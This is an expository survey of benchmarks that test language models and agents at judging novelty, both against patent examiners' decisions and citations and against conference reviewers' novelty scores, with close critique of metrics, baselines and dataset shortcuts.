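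Lei and Wright found that patents with a higher missed share were more likely to succeed at the EPO, even among patents that the same examiner had handled in the same field and year. If examiners searched everything equally hard, these patents should be weaker, because more undiscovered prior art might defeat them. Their explanation is that an American examiner needs documents to justify a rejection but not a grant, so examiners search hardest when an application looks weak and stop early when it looks sound. Many weak patents get through anyway because a persistent applicant can wear the examiner down. The published version, *Why weak patents?* (2017), likewise concluded that examiners can identify a substantial portion of the weak patents they issue.

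If that is right, a short list of citations may mean the examiner thought the invention was clearly new, and counting uncited but similar patents is a poor way to measure error. The same point also weakens the case that extra hours alone would help. The economist William Matcham is more positive about the present system. His model of the negotiation between applicant and examiner, in *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination*, implied that screening is relatively effective, largely because examiners are well motivated.

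### Does disagreement mean that somebody is wrong?

Two examiners can cite completely different documents against the same claim and both be right. In the travel-case example, one might reject the claim over the Japanese camera case, and another over the cabin bag and the pushchair manual together.

Two examiners can cite mostly different documents even if their searches are perfect. Suppose ten earlier patents could each defeat a claim, and both examiners find all ten. A rejection needs only one or two documents, so each examiner cites two, chosen at random. On average, 20% of one examiner's citations would appear on the other's list. Wada observed about the same overlap between the USPTO and EPO. Real searches surely do miss documents, but we can't tell how many from the overlap figures.

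The studies account for other innocent explanations to different degrees. Wada included only applications with the same technical content, but applicants can still word or amend their claims differently at each office. De Rassenfosse and colleagues accounted for different standards and the number of claims, but not for how the claims were worded. Lemley and Sampat compared examiners within one office, which avoids differences in law, and relied on near-random assignment. Their study is therefore the best evidence that the choice of examiner changes the outcome. But all of these studies compare examiners with other examiners, and none involved rereading the documents to see who was right.

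According to de Rassenfosse and colleagues, Paradise and colleagues examined 1,167 claims in 74 American patents on human genetic material by hand and judged 448 of them, or 38%, to be problematic. Those patents came from one unusually contentious field, so the figure is unlikely to apply to patents in general. Court decisions are a worse guide to the overall error rate. In one study that Chien cites, courts wholly or partly invalidated 42% of the patents they reviewed, but only about one patent in a thousand is litigated to trial.

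Official data do not settle the question either. In 2016 GAO found that the USPTO had set no goals or indicators for the quality of its searches and might not be collecting enough information to assess that quality. The Sunwater Institute (2024) still had to ask the office to publish more detailed figures on wrongly allowed and wrongly rejected claims, broken down by claim and technology, and to pay an independent body to review a random sample of applications each year.

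### Human scores for comparison with language models

If a test treated the documents American examiners cited in rejections as the correct answers, European examiners would have a recall of 16% and a precision of 22%, based on Wada's counts. Japanese examiners would have a recall of 13% and a precision of 11%. The offices cited only about three to four patents per invention. A model that returns a hundred documents has many more chances to include the right one, so its recall should not be compared with the examiners' recall.

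The closest human baseline for a model's decisions is the 69% agreement between the USPTO and EPO in Lemley and Sampat's data. The USPTO granted 78% of those applications, so a model that always predicted a grant would match its decisions more often than the EPO did. Macro-F1 is therefore a better measure than raw agreement. If we treat the USPTO's decisions as correct, the EPO's decisions score 0.65 and always predicting a grant scores 0.44. These figures cover the whole decision to grant, which also depends on obviousness and other requirements, so they are not benchmarks for novelty alone.

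Examiners' citations are an imperfect standard even for a model that outperforms these figures. If a model finds a scientific paper that discloses the whole invention, and the examiner cited two patents instead, the model's better answer counts as an error. If the examiner found nothing and granted the patent, a model that correctly finds earlier work disclosing the whole invention appears to have wrongly judged it old. Chien warns that tools trained mainly on examiners' citations will reinforce the neglect of non-patent literature. In a fairer test, an expert would read any document on which the model and the examiner differ and check it against each element of the claim.

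## How language models do on real patent applications

Patent offices publish their examiners' decisions and the documents those decisions were based on, so researchers can give a language model the same application and compare its results with the examiner's. Four of the tests described here mostly measure how well the model compares an application with an earlier document, because the model receives that document or a short list that contains it. In a fifth test, published in October 2026, the model has to find the documents itself among about a million patents.

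### Comparing a claim with a document in hand

Ikoma and Mitamura (2025) built the test in *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* from 3,975 American computing patents and applications that an examiner had at first rejected for lack of novelty. Each item pairs a claim with the paragraphs the examiner cited, and "novel" means only that the claim is new compared with those paragraphs. The right answer is "not novel" for the half of the items that use the original claim, and "novel" for the half that use the amended version the office later granted.

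When models saw both a patent claim and an earlier document, the best score was 62.4%, where guessing would get 50%. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, got that score after seeing two worked examples and writing an explanation before each answer. GPT-4o scored at most 58.0% with the earlier document, but 72.9% when it saw only the claim.

Nobody can judge novelty without prior art, so the model must have used some other clue, most likely the length of the claim. Applicants usually overcome a rejection by adding detail, and in the training data granted claims averaged 216 words and rejected ones 112. Ikoma and Mitamura balanced claim lengths in their training and validation data but not in the main test set, where a model could still do well by assuming that long claims were new. One of the two authors also judged 20 length-balanced items, and got 13 right from the claim alone and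 12 with the cited text.

*Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with European applications and took more care over such clues. Its dataset, FiNE-Patents, has 3,658 claims from computing and telecommunications, half as the applicant filed them and half as the EPO granted them. The model gets the full text of the closest earlier document, which averages about 11,700 words. Knappich and colleagues balanced the claim lengths throughout and deleted the bracketed numbers that refer to parts of a drawing, because applicants often add these late in the process.

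This still left some clues. A small classifier that Knappich and colleagues trained on the claims alone was right 75.2% of the time. A simpler model, whose workings they could inspect, relied on words such as "wherein" and "characterized", the number of features, the punctuation and the technical field. The best language model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, read the earlier document and was right 69.1% of the time, or 70.7% when the researchers combined several of its attempts.

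The classifier scored higher, but it is no use to an examiner because it would give the same answer whatever the prior art contained. The language models do seem to have compared the texts. Qwen3.5-397B scored 67.5% on 278 claims that the classifier had got wrong. A smaller Qwen model fell from 61.4% to 53.7%, close to guessing, without the earlier document. So about 70% is a fair estimate of how often the best of these models could tell whether one document disclosed one claim. Knappich and colleagues did not measure how often a second examiner would have agreed with the first.

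### What models misread

In Ikoma and Mitamura's best setting, Llama 3 70B answered "novel" for 311 of 390 claims. It recognised only a third of the claims that examiners had rejected, catching matches that were obvious in the text and missing the rest. When it answered "not novel", it was right 81% of the time. It therefore wrongly called claims novel far more often than it wrongly called them not novel.

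Ikoma and Mitamura read 20 of the model's explanations and found none that invented content. Six of the 20 verdicts were wrong, all of them false "new" verdicts. In three, the model missed something the cited text implied but did not state. In two, it overlooked part of the text, and in one, it failed to match an element to its counterpart.

One claim required a memory system that creates and stores parity, which is extra data used to detect errors. The cited text never mentioned parity, but it described moving data from one part of the memory to another. Ikoma and Mitamura thought this implied that the system created and stored parity there, while the model judged that it did not. Patent law counts an unstated feature only if the document necessarily implies it, so the model's answer might be correct on a strict reading.

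Another claim included a "latent modification instruction". The earlier document described a "speculative instruction prefix", which the examiner treated as an example of one. The model did not match the two, although a specific example discloses the general idea, just as a document that describes copper discloses metal. Its verdict of "novel" was still correct because the applicant had by then added other details to the claim, so a test that scored only verdicts would have missed the error.

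Models can also write an appropriate analysis of the documents and then pick the wrong label. This happened frequently when Ikoma and Mitamura named the two answers "Novel" and "Non-Novel", so they changed "Non-Novel" to "Found".

FiNE-Patents can test a model's analysis as well as its verdict, because European examiners often state which passage discloses each feature of a claim. Knappich and colleagues had models produce the same kind of breakdown, like the claim chart for the travel case. When Qwen3.5-397B examined one feature at a time, it found 39% of the passages the examiner had cited for that feature. Only 17% of the passages it returned were ones the examiner had cited, though some of the others may have disclosed the feature just as well.

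The model was better at finding what was new. Knappich and colleagues compared the features the model marked as new with the words applicants had added to get their claims granted. The model marked 82% of the added text as new, and 54% of the text it marked had been added. When it examined the whole claim at once, these figures were 53% and 45%.

The more careful procedure made the final verdicts less accurate. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 63.3%, and the share of claims it called novel dropped from 51% to 30%. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy also fell, from 61.4% to 57.9%, but the share it called novel rose from 69% to 88%.

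Judging anticipation is difficult partly because the verdict depends on every feature of the claim. A claim in FiNE-Patents has about six features. If a model judged each one correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all six right for only 53% of claims. When the document discloses the whole claim, a mistake about a single feature is enough for the model to wrongly call the claim new.

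Better retrieval would not have helped the smaller model much. Its accuracy was 61.5% with the passages it had found itself and 61.6% when Knappich and colleagues gave it the passages the examiner had cited. It evidently had more trouble deciding whether a passage disclosed a feature than finding the passage.

### Anticipated, obvious or allowable

Real examiners also have to consider obviousness. Lim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *PANORAMA*, collected 8,143 American applications from 2015 to 2024 and split the examiner's work into three tasks. GPT-4o did best on the first two of these and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the third:

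| Task | Best model without extra training | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the documents cited against a claim from eight candidates | 51.0% | 0.5% |
| Pick the cited paragraph from five in one document | 56.1% | 19.8% |
| Decide whether a claim is anticipated, obvious or allowable | 48.3% | 33.5% |

For the document task, a model had to name every cited document and no others. GPT-4o managed this for 80% of anticipated claims when it answered directly, but for only 27% of obvious ones, where the examiner had often combined several documents.

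Claude's 48.3% for decisions is slightly below the 50.4% that a program would get by always answering "obvious". Of the 2,884 claims in this task, examiners had rejected 1,453 as obvious and 834 as anticipated, and had allowed 597. On macro-F1, which gives the three outcomes equal weight, Claude scored 0.45 and the constant answer would score 0.22, so Claude was distinguishing between the outcomes, though not well. A simple classifier that Knappich and colleagues trained for the same task, using only the wording of the claims, reached 0.41. Apart from Claude, no model in Lim and colleagues' main comparison scored that high without extra training.

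The number of documents supplied with each claim may also reveal the answer. An anticipated claim usually comes with one document and an obvious claim often comes with several, so a model could learn to tell them apart by counting. Lim and colleagues raised the macro-F1 of small models to as much as 0.52 by training them on examples from the dataset, and some of that gain could have come from counting documents.

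The instructions also changed the verdicts. Given the same claims and documents, GPT-4o correctly identified 74% of the obvious claims and 9% of the allowable ones when it answered directly, but 24% and 72% when it had to reason first. Lim and colleagues also tried a prompt that set out the steps in the USPTO's guidelines, which improved GPT-4o's score but slightly lowered those of Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

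In *PatRe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write whole office actions. Their benchmark contains the correspondence for 480 recent American patents, including 1,075 office actions. A model's decision counts as correct if it matches the examiner's. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 52.8%. Always answering "allow" would have scored 44.6%.

Showing GPT-5 mini earlier documents made little difference to these decisions. It was right 51.4% of the time without any, 50.0% with the documents that came up in the real examination, and 52.7% with a mix of relevant documents and other search results. A decision about novelty should depend heavily on the prior art, so the model was probably deciding largely on other grounds.

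Models in PatRe often rejected applications that the examiner had allowed, and invented conflicts with earlier work to justify the rejection. This is the opposite of what Ikoma and Mitamura saw. Wang and colleagues report that models raised novelty objections that the examiner had not made at a rate of 47.5%, and missed real ones at a rate of 40.3%. Perhaps a model looks for faults when it has to write a formal examiner's letter, and for differences when it has to compare two texts. Correcting for a model's bias requires first measuring it on the same task and prompt.

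The office actions were also much better in style than in reasoning. Another language model graded them out of ten, and GPT-5 mini's earned 7.8 for legal style but 3.1 for soundness, even when it was given the right documents. When GPT-5 mini wrote the applicant's reply to a rejection, it earned 8.7 for soundness. Finding faults in someone else's argument seems much easier for these models than working out whether an invention is new. Three human experts also graded a sample, and their scores correlated reasonably well with the automatic ones (0.68).

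Most of the models in these four tests are much weaker than the best now available, so the scores probably understate what a current model could do when given a document. But the clues in the wording and the uneven mix of decisions would affect a newer model's score just as much.

### Searching a million patents

Much of the PatRe team went on to test the whole job in *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Their benchmark, PatEx-Bench, consists of 1,000 American applications as originally filed, with the examiner's first office action on each as the answer. The examiners cited 2,946 patents and 178 scientific papers, about three documents per application. The agent searches a collection of 1,011,901 patents and 52,105 papers that includes the cited ones, but for each application it may search only documents from before the filing date.

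An agent gets up to 50 steps. It can search by exact keywords, by ranked keywords or with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that a program can find texts with similar meanings. The results show only titles, abstracts and basic details such as dates, so the agent has to open a document to see more, including a patent's claims. It finishes by writing an office action that names the documents it relies on.

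Wang and colleagues measure recall at each of these stages. For application $i$, let $E_i$ be the documents that the examiner cited, $S_i$ those that appeared in the agent's search results, $V_i$ those that it opened, and $R_i$ those that it relied on in its office action. Then

$$\text{searched}_i = \frac{|E_i \cap S_i|}{|E_i|}, \qquad \text{visited}_i = \frac{|E_i \cap V_i|}{|E_i|}, \qquad \text{selected}_i = \frac{|E_i \cap R_i|}{|E_i|}$$

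and the benchmark averages each one over all the applications. If an examiner cited four documents and the agent's searches brought up two of them, of which it opened one and relied on it, its searched recall would be 50% and the other two measures would be 25%.

| Agent | Searched | Visited | Selected | Decision matches examiner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.7% | 35.6% | 32.4% | 87.0% |
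| Qwen3.8-Max | 41.4% | 30.1% | 29.1% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.1% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 35.5% | 21.8% | 19.5% | 87.6% |
| PatEx-Agent-4B | 38.7% | 23.2% | 18.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23.2% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 69.7% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall at every stage, but slightly more than half of the examiners' documents never appeared in its search results. It found another 13% but did not open them, and opened another 3% without relying on them. About three-quarters of the documents it missed were therefore ones its searches did not find. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found nearly as many of the examiners' documents but left more of them unopened.

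Deciding from abstracts which documents to open is hard. In the travel-case example, the Japanese application described its brake in paragraph 21, and an abstract about a camera case might well not mention the brake. Wang and colleagues describe one application for which the agent's search found the examiner's document, but the agent never opened or used it.

### Agreement with the examiner's decision

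Claude Opus 5 reached the examiner's decision in 87.0% of cases while relying on fewer than a third of the examiner's documents. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, matched the examiner's decision 0.6 percentage points more often while relying on fewer than a fifth. With 1,000 applications, that difference could easily be chance, but Claude Opus 5's much higher recall of the examiner's documents plainly did not make it match the examiner's decisions more often.

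An agent could do this by rejecting almost everything. If it always answered "reject", its score would equal the share of rejections in the data, but Wang and colleagues don't include this baseline in their results. Their earlier benchmark, PatRe, gives a rough idea of how high that score might be. Its 480 patents received 435 non-final rejections, the kind that usually begins the correspondence. If no patent received more than one, 91% of the patents began with a rejection. The true share is lower if some received two, but PatRe includes only applications that eventually succeeded, and unsuccessful ones presumably begin with a rejection even more often.

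If PatEx-Bench is similar, always answering "reject" could match or beat every agent in the table. An accuracy of 87% is then not evidence that an agent can judge novelty. PatRe's much lower scores are consistent with this, because nearly half of its decisions were allowances and a habit of rejecting did not pay. (PatRe's models also had to tell non-final rejections from final ones.)

The grounds for the decisions are more informative than the decisions themselves, because an agent that rejects a claim as anticipated gets full credit for its decision even if the examiner thought the claim was new and objected only to unclear wording. PatEx-Bench compares the legal grounds in the agent's office action with the examiner's, and Claude Opus 5 had the best F1 score, 0.57.

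### Agents and simpler search tools

An embedding search on its own did about as well as the best agent at finding patents. The first 100 results from PatEmbed-Large, an embedding model built for patents, included 46.0% of the examiners' patents, compared with 45.7% for the first 100 patents in Claude Opus 5's searches. In the first ten results, PatEmbed-Large found 22.7% and Claude Opus 5 found 19.3%.

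The agent had a weaker embedding model, which found 31.9% of the patents in 100 results on its own, so searching repeatedly with rewritten queries and several kinds of search seems to have added about 14 percentage points. A strong agent with PatEmbed-Large might do better than either. But when Wang and colleagues gave PatEmbed-Large to the small Qwen3.5-4B, its searched recall rose only from 23.2% to 24.6%, and its selected recall fell slightly. The extra results may have made it harder for the model to choose among them.

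An embedding search leaves somebody with 100 documents to read. The agent reads some of them and produces a shorter list with reasons, but it leaves out about a third of the relevant documents it found.

Training on good searches raised a small model's searched recall above that of a much larger one. Wang and colleagues had GLM-5.3, a larger model than the one they planned to train, carry out 10,000 searches. They kept about 3,000 in which it had refined its queries sensibly and supported its conclusions with documents it had opened, then trained Qwen3.5-4B on these to make PatEx-Agent-4B. Searched recall rose from 23.2% to 38.7%, compared with 30.4% for a Qwen model with about a hundred times as many parameters. The choice of searches mattered, since training on 3,000 random ones left selected recall almost unchanged.

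### How far to trust the recall figures

Wang and colleagues checked that the collection contained every document the examiner had cited, so an agent never had to look elsewhere. This makes the benchmark easier in one important way than a real search, where an examiner has no such guarantee. The collection has no product manuals, catalogues or websites, and is presumably missing many foreign patents.

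The size of the collection matters too. If an embedding search ranks the right document 50th among a million patents, it would rank it around 500th among ten million with the same mix of subjects, because about ten times as many documents would rank above it. The results for papers fit this pattern. Qwen3.8-Max's searches found 69.6% of the cited papers, compared with 41.4% overall, and there were only about 52,000 papers to search. But papers might also be easier to find for other reasons, and the sample of 178 is small.

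On the other hand, an agent gets no credit for an equally good document that the examiner did not cite. Claude's 32.4% is twice what European examiners would have scored by Wada's count, but the comparison favors the agent because it searched a smaller collection that was certain to contain the answers. PatEx-Bench also does not report precision, so an agent could raise its selected recall by citing more documents, whether or not they were relevant.

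Average recall also doesn't show how often an agent found enough to defeat a claim, which is what someone asking whether an idea is new would most like to know. If an examiner combined two patents to show that a claim was obvious, an agent that found one of them would have a recall of 50% but might have no case against the claim. An agent with a recall of only 25% could have enough to defeat a claim if it found one of four cited documents and that document anticipated the claim by itself.

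### AI search inside patent offices

The USPTO has begun to run AI searches before an examiner starts work on an application. According to the website Live in the Future (2026), the office launched its Automated Search Pilot Program on 20 October 2025. Applicants pay between $90 and $450, depending on their size. An internal AI tool produces a notice that lists up to ten earlier documents, ranked by relevance.

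If nothing on the list looks close, that is only weak evidence that the invention is new. In PatEx-Bench, the first ten results from even the best embedding search included fewer than a quarter of the patents that examiners had cited. The USPTO's tool is different and searches a different collection, so its recall could be higher or lower.

The EPO's planned pilot, in which AI would help draft office actions, carries a different risk. PatRe's models wrote fluent office actions with poor reasoning, and a rushed examiner could find such a draft hard to reject. A table linking each feature to a passage, as in FiNE-Patents, would be quicker to check than a page of legal prose.

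Patent offices also have to keep applications confidential before publication. Knappich and colleagues focused on open-weight models because examination requires privacy that is difficult to guarantee when data goes to an outside company. An office could run a small model such as PatEx-Agent-4B on its own computers, though with lower recall than Claude's.

Wider use of these tools will also make later tests harder to interpret. If examiners see an AI tool's results before they search, some of their citations will come from its list, much as American examiners already draw on European search reports. A model that searches similarly will then match the examiners more often, even if it hasn't improved at finding the earlier work they all miss.

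## How models compare with peer reviewers' novelty scores

No examiner rules on whether a research idea is new, so the nearest substitute is peer reviewers' novelty scores. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, asked reviewers to score each submission's novelty in 2022 and 2023 and made the reviews public. Schopf and Färber drew the 1,381 ideas in their benchmark, RINoBench, from those submissions. Language models reproduced the reviewers' scores about as well as guessing would. But reviewers often disagree about novelty, and their scores also reflect how good they think a paper is, so a model could do badly on this test and still be able to recognise earlier work.

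### Scores close to guesswork

Schopf and Färber had a language model condense each paper into a problem, an objective and a proposed solution. The judge compared this summary with the abstracts of works cited in the paper, gave the paper a score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel) and explained the score.

Of the seven models tested on 277 ideas, GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1, at 17.2 out of 100. Its scores were off by 0.93 points on average. None of the seven correctly identified any of the 15 ideas in the "not novel" class, and most of their scores were 3 or 4. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) gave the same test to six other models, most of them newer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest macro-F1 of these, at 17.1, and only Gemini 3 Pro occasionally used the extreme scores.

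Neither paper gives figures for a judge that ignores the ideas altogether, but they can be calculated from the test set, which has 15, 60, 87, 81 and 34 ideas with scores of 1 to 5. Always answering 3 gives a mean error of

$$\frac{15(2) + 60(1) + 87(0) + 81(1) + 34(2)}{277} = \frac{239}{277} \approx 0.86$$

which is better than GPT-5's. A judge that picks one of the five scores at random has an expected recall of 0.2 for every class, and its precision for a class is about that class's share of the ideas, $p_k$. Its macro-F1 is therefore about

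$$\frac{100}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{2(0.2)\,p_k}{0.2 + p_k} \approx 18.5$$

which is higher than any of the 13 models' scores. The last five rows of this table come from the same kind of calculation, not from either paper:

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5 | 1.04 |
| Random guess from 1 to 5 | 18.5 | 1.44 |
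| Coin toss between 3 and 4 | 15.1 | 0.95 |
| Always 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |
| Always 4 | 9.1 | 1.03 |
| Whichever of 3 and 4 is nearer the reviewers' score | 30.5 | 0.45 |

Llama 3.3 70B performed almost the same as if it had answered 4 every time. GPT-5 did only slightly better than a coin toss between 3 and 4. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower mean error than always answering 3 would give, so their scores may reflect a little of what the reviewers saw.

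The models weren't necessarily worse than random guessing, because a single answer can noticeably change macro-F1 when one class has only 15 ideas. If GPT-5 had answered 1 for just one idea and been right, its macro-F1 would have risen by about 2.5 points, above the random guesser's.

Schopf and colleagues attribute the low scores to a bias towards medium novelty, but the models were also poor at telling the more novel ideas from the less novel ones. A judge that never used 1, 2 or 5, but always picked whichever of 3 and 4 was nearer the reviewers' score, would have a macro-F1 of 30.5. The models scored far below that, so the bias alone can't explain their scores.

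### Similar reasons, different scores

GPT-5's written reasons looked much better than its scores. They covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Fewer than 1% of GPT-5's points lacked support in the idea or the related papers.

The coverage figures are probably generous. GPT-4.1 compared the texts, and the benchmark calculated recall for each idea as

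$$\min\left(1, \frac{N_{\text{supported}}}{N_{\text{gold}}}\right)$$

where $N_{\text{gold}}$ is the number of points the reviewers made and $N_{\text{supported}}$ is the number of the model's points that the reviewers' text supports. If the reviewers made two points and the model made one of them twice, it could get full marks. GPT-5 also wrote at length, which gave it more chances to match something.

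Still, some of the disagreements seem to be about how to weigh facts that both sides accept. Schopf and colleagues describe an idea for using neural networks to learn Green's functions, which help solve differential equations. The reviewers' score was 1 because this was already known. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed that the core components were well established, but called the combination "somewhat novel" and gave it a 3. Another idea was about what disagreement among several models reveals. The reviewers' score was 5 because it established a new theoretical link. Claude noted that earlier work had not explicitly made the link, but considered the idea incremental and gave it a 4.

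Schopf and colleagues concluded that models often contain more information about an idea's novelty than their scores reflect, and tried to extract that information directly. In their method, a model reasons about an idea without giving a score. A simple classifier, trained on the reviewers' scores for other ideas, then predicts a score from the model's internal activations at the end of its reasoning. The model receives a description of that score and writes a justification that fits it.

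With nine open-weight models, this method had a macro-F1 of between 20.0 and 25.2. Schopf and colleagues report an average improvement of 22.3% over the best competing method, which is a relative gain and amounts to roughly four points. The method is better than random guessing on this measure, but its mean error was 1.0 to 1.1, worse than always answering 3. (They reasonably object that mean error rewards a judge for staying in the middle.)

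This is only weak evidence that the models had worked out how novel the ideas were. Averaged over the nine models, the classifier scored 22.3 when it read the end of the reasoning, but it already scored 20.0 at the first token, before the model had written any comparison. The researchers also justified reading the end of the reasoning with results from the same 277 test ideas, which may make the method look better than it is. The second-best score, 24.4, came from Gemma 3 4B, a small model. About 40% of the points in its justifications had no basis in the idea or the related papers, so the classifier probably wasn't detecting a careful comparison with earlier work.

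### Written assessments without scores

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NovBench*, tested written assessments alone. They paired 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a natural language processing conference, with the reviewers' comments on novelty. A model receives the sentences from a paper's introduction that describe what is new and writes positive, neutral and negative comments on the paper's novelty. In two of the three set-ups it gets no retrieved material, so it mostly has to judge the authors' case for novelty.

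The models made few of the reviewers' points. GPT-4o matched at most 24% of the reviewers' comments, and the best model trained on peer reviews, SEA-E, matched 27%. Two comments counted as a match if their embeddings were similar enough, so the true overlap could be higher or lower. Adding retrieved material usually didn't help.

The benchmark's measure of "correctness" is less informative than its name suggests. It is

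$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - t_i|$$

where $p_i$ and $t_i$ are the shares of the model's and the reviewers' comments that are positive, neutral or negative. If 60% of both sets were positive and 40% negative, the model would get full marks even if its comments were about completely different things. The "relevance" measure, which compares the assessment with the authors' own claims, gave human reviewers 2.8 out of 5 and GPT-4o up to 3.7. It seems to reward a model for repeating what the authors wrote.

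Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o made fewer negative comments than the reviewers, while SEA-S, another model trained on peer reviews, made many more. But *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written reviews, found that a system called SEA was more lenient than human reviewers. SEA judged the contribution novel in 83% of its claims about novelty, compared with 62% for the human reviewers. As with patents, leniency seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

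*PRISM* also measured how well the retrieved literature supported each claim. For both humans and models, claims that a paper was novel had better support than claims that it wasn't, because the benchmark counts a search that finds no close match as support for "novel". A reviewer who called every paper novel would score well on this measure, particularly if the search was poor.

### How far reviewers agree

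Many of the reviewers' scores were too inconsistent for Schopf and Färber to use. They started with 6,410 submissions and kept only the 3,535 whose novelty scores were all within one point of each other. The number dropped somewhat overstates how much reviewers disagreed, because each reviewer scored technical and empirical novelty separately. A paper could be dropped because its technical and empirical scores differed, even if its reviewers agreed completely.

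Experts also disagree when they rate ideas instead of finished papers. *Navigating Ideation Space* analysed the scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, that experts gave to 98 research ideas. Two experts gave the same idea the same score 19.6% of the time and were within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25.

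Agreement was much higher in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025). Two of its authors sorted 51 ideas, most of them machine-generated, into "novel", "moderately novel" and "not novel", with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. They worked together and looked at the same closely related papers, which probably helped. Patent examiners also seem to agree more when they start from the same documents. Some disagreements arose because an expert drew on wider knowledge of the field, or because the line between "novel" and "moderately novel" was subjective. In a follow-up with only two categories, the experts disagreed eight times, and in four of those cases one had overlooked details in a paper.

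ICLR reviewers agree only weakly on whether a paper is good overall. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimated that the correlation between two reviewers' initial ratings of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. At least until 2025, it fell because fewer papers stood out, which made ordinary differences of opinion matter more. Reviewers didn't differ more about each paper than before. Expertise may help. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) found that the correlation at ICLR 2023 was 0.24 among reviewers with low confidence and 0.49 among the most confident, who made up only 10% of reviewers. Agreement was also weak in older studies of other fields. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies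 of journals and found a mean kappa of 0.17.

Keeping only the papers on which reviewers agree doesn't guarantee accurate labels. Reviewers can change their scores after reading the authors' reply and one another's comments. Arbuzov and colleagues found that this roughly doubled the correlation between reviewers in 2025, from 0.15 to 0.33. But when another conference, NeurIPS, sent 882 papers to two separate committees in 2021, the correlation between the committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after. Discussion can make reviewers in one group agree more with each other without making them agree more with a second group. If RINoBench uses scores from after the discussion, as seems likely, some of the agreement it selected for may have come from discussion within the group.

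### How well a model could do

Disagreement between experts limits how closely any model can match them, but the limit is higher than it may seem. *Navigating Ideation Space* reports a correlation of 0.37 between its system's novelty scores and the experts' average scores, and argues that this is close to the practical upper bound because the experts agree so little with one another. However, an average of several experts is more reliable than one expert. Suppose that each expert's score is a shared view plus independent noise, and that two experts' scores have a correlation of $r$. A judge that knew the shared view exactly would then have a correlation with the average of $k$ experts of

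$$\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}}$$

If the correlation $r$ between two experts' scores is about 0.26, the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach is 0.51 with one expert's scores, 0.64 with the average of two experts' and 0.71 with the average of three. A correlation of 0.37 therefore leaves plenty of room for improvement.

A fairer test is whether a model agrees with experts as well as another expert would. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a panel of models had a correlation of 0.39 with the experts on the same 98 ideas, almost the same as the human figure the study used for comparison. But the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.30 to +0.25, so the panel could be considerably worse or better than a human expert.

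Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, studied 182 ICLR 2025 submissions whose reviews discussed novelty. They reported that a system built on GPT-4.1 agreed with reviewers' conclusions about novelty 75.3% of the time, while two reviewers of the same paper agreed with each other 62.8% of the time. The system retrieved related papers and compared them with the submission. A higher rate than the reviewers' is possible in principle, since a system that gives the typical view would agree with most reviewers. But the comparison favours the system, because GPT-4.1 also rewrote the reviewers' scattered comments as the reference assessments and judged whether the system's conclusions matched them, and because Afzal and colleagues had designed the system's instructions by studying the same 182 papers. When the system's conclusion differed from a reviewer's, the system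 was usually more positive.

### Do the scores measure novelty?

ICLR's two fields were called "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance", so a reviewer who thought a paper was new but unimportant could not score novelty and significance separately. Even perfect agreement between reviewers would therefore not show that they were scoring novelty alone.

Liu and Zhai tested how much this matters. For each field, they took 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring papers whose reviewers closely agreed. The scores nearly matched ICLR's decisions. The conference accepted 88 of the 100 papers with high technical novelty scores and rejected 99 of the 100 with low ones.

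They then ran eight automated novelty systems on the papers. Seven produced scores whose correlations with the reviewers' scores were between −0.20 and 0.18. The eighth, RAG-Novelty, has a language model read a paper's title and abstract along with information about related papers. Its scores had a correlation with the reviewers' of 0.69 for technical novelty and 0.58 for empirical novelty. For technical novelty, it would score a high-novelty paper above a low-novelty one 89% of the time.

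RAG-Novelty's success depended little on the earlier work it retrieved. When Liu and Zhai swapped the information retrieved for each paper with that retrieved for another paper chosen at random, the correlation for technical novelty fell only from 0.69 to 0.68. The system also usually didn't lower its score when the earlier work included an exact copy of the paper. It must have been judging almost entirely from the title and abstract.

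The correlation also disappeared when Liu and Zhai looked only at accepted papers, which they interpret as evidence that the system was detecting quality. This evidence is weaker than it looks because 88 of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample came from the high-novelty group. With so little variation in novelty, even a good measure of it might have had a correlation near zero.

The test with swapped papers is much stronger, but it doesn't show which features of the abstracts the model used. Its choices may have been based on good writing and impressive results, or on enough knowledge of the field to tell that an idea was unusual. Liu and Zhai found that GPT-5 mini could predict acceptance nearly as well from a thoroughly reworded abstract as from the original. It could rarely name the conference, so it probably wasn't relying only on memorised papers.

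### What a low score means

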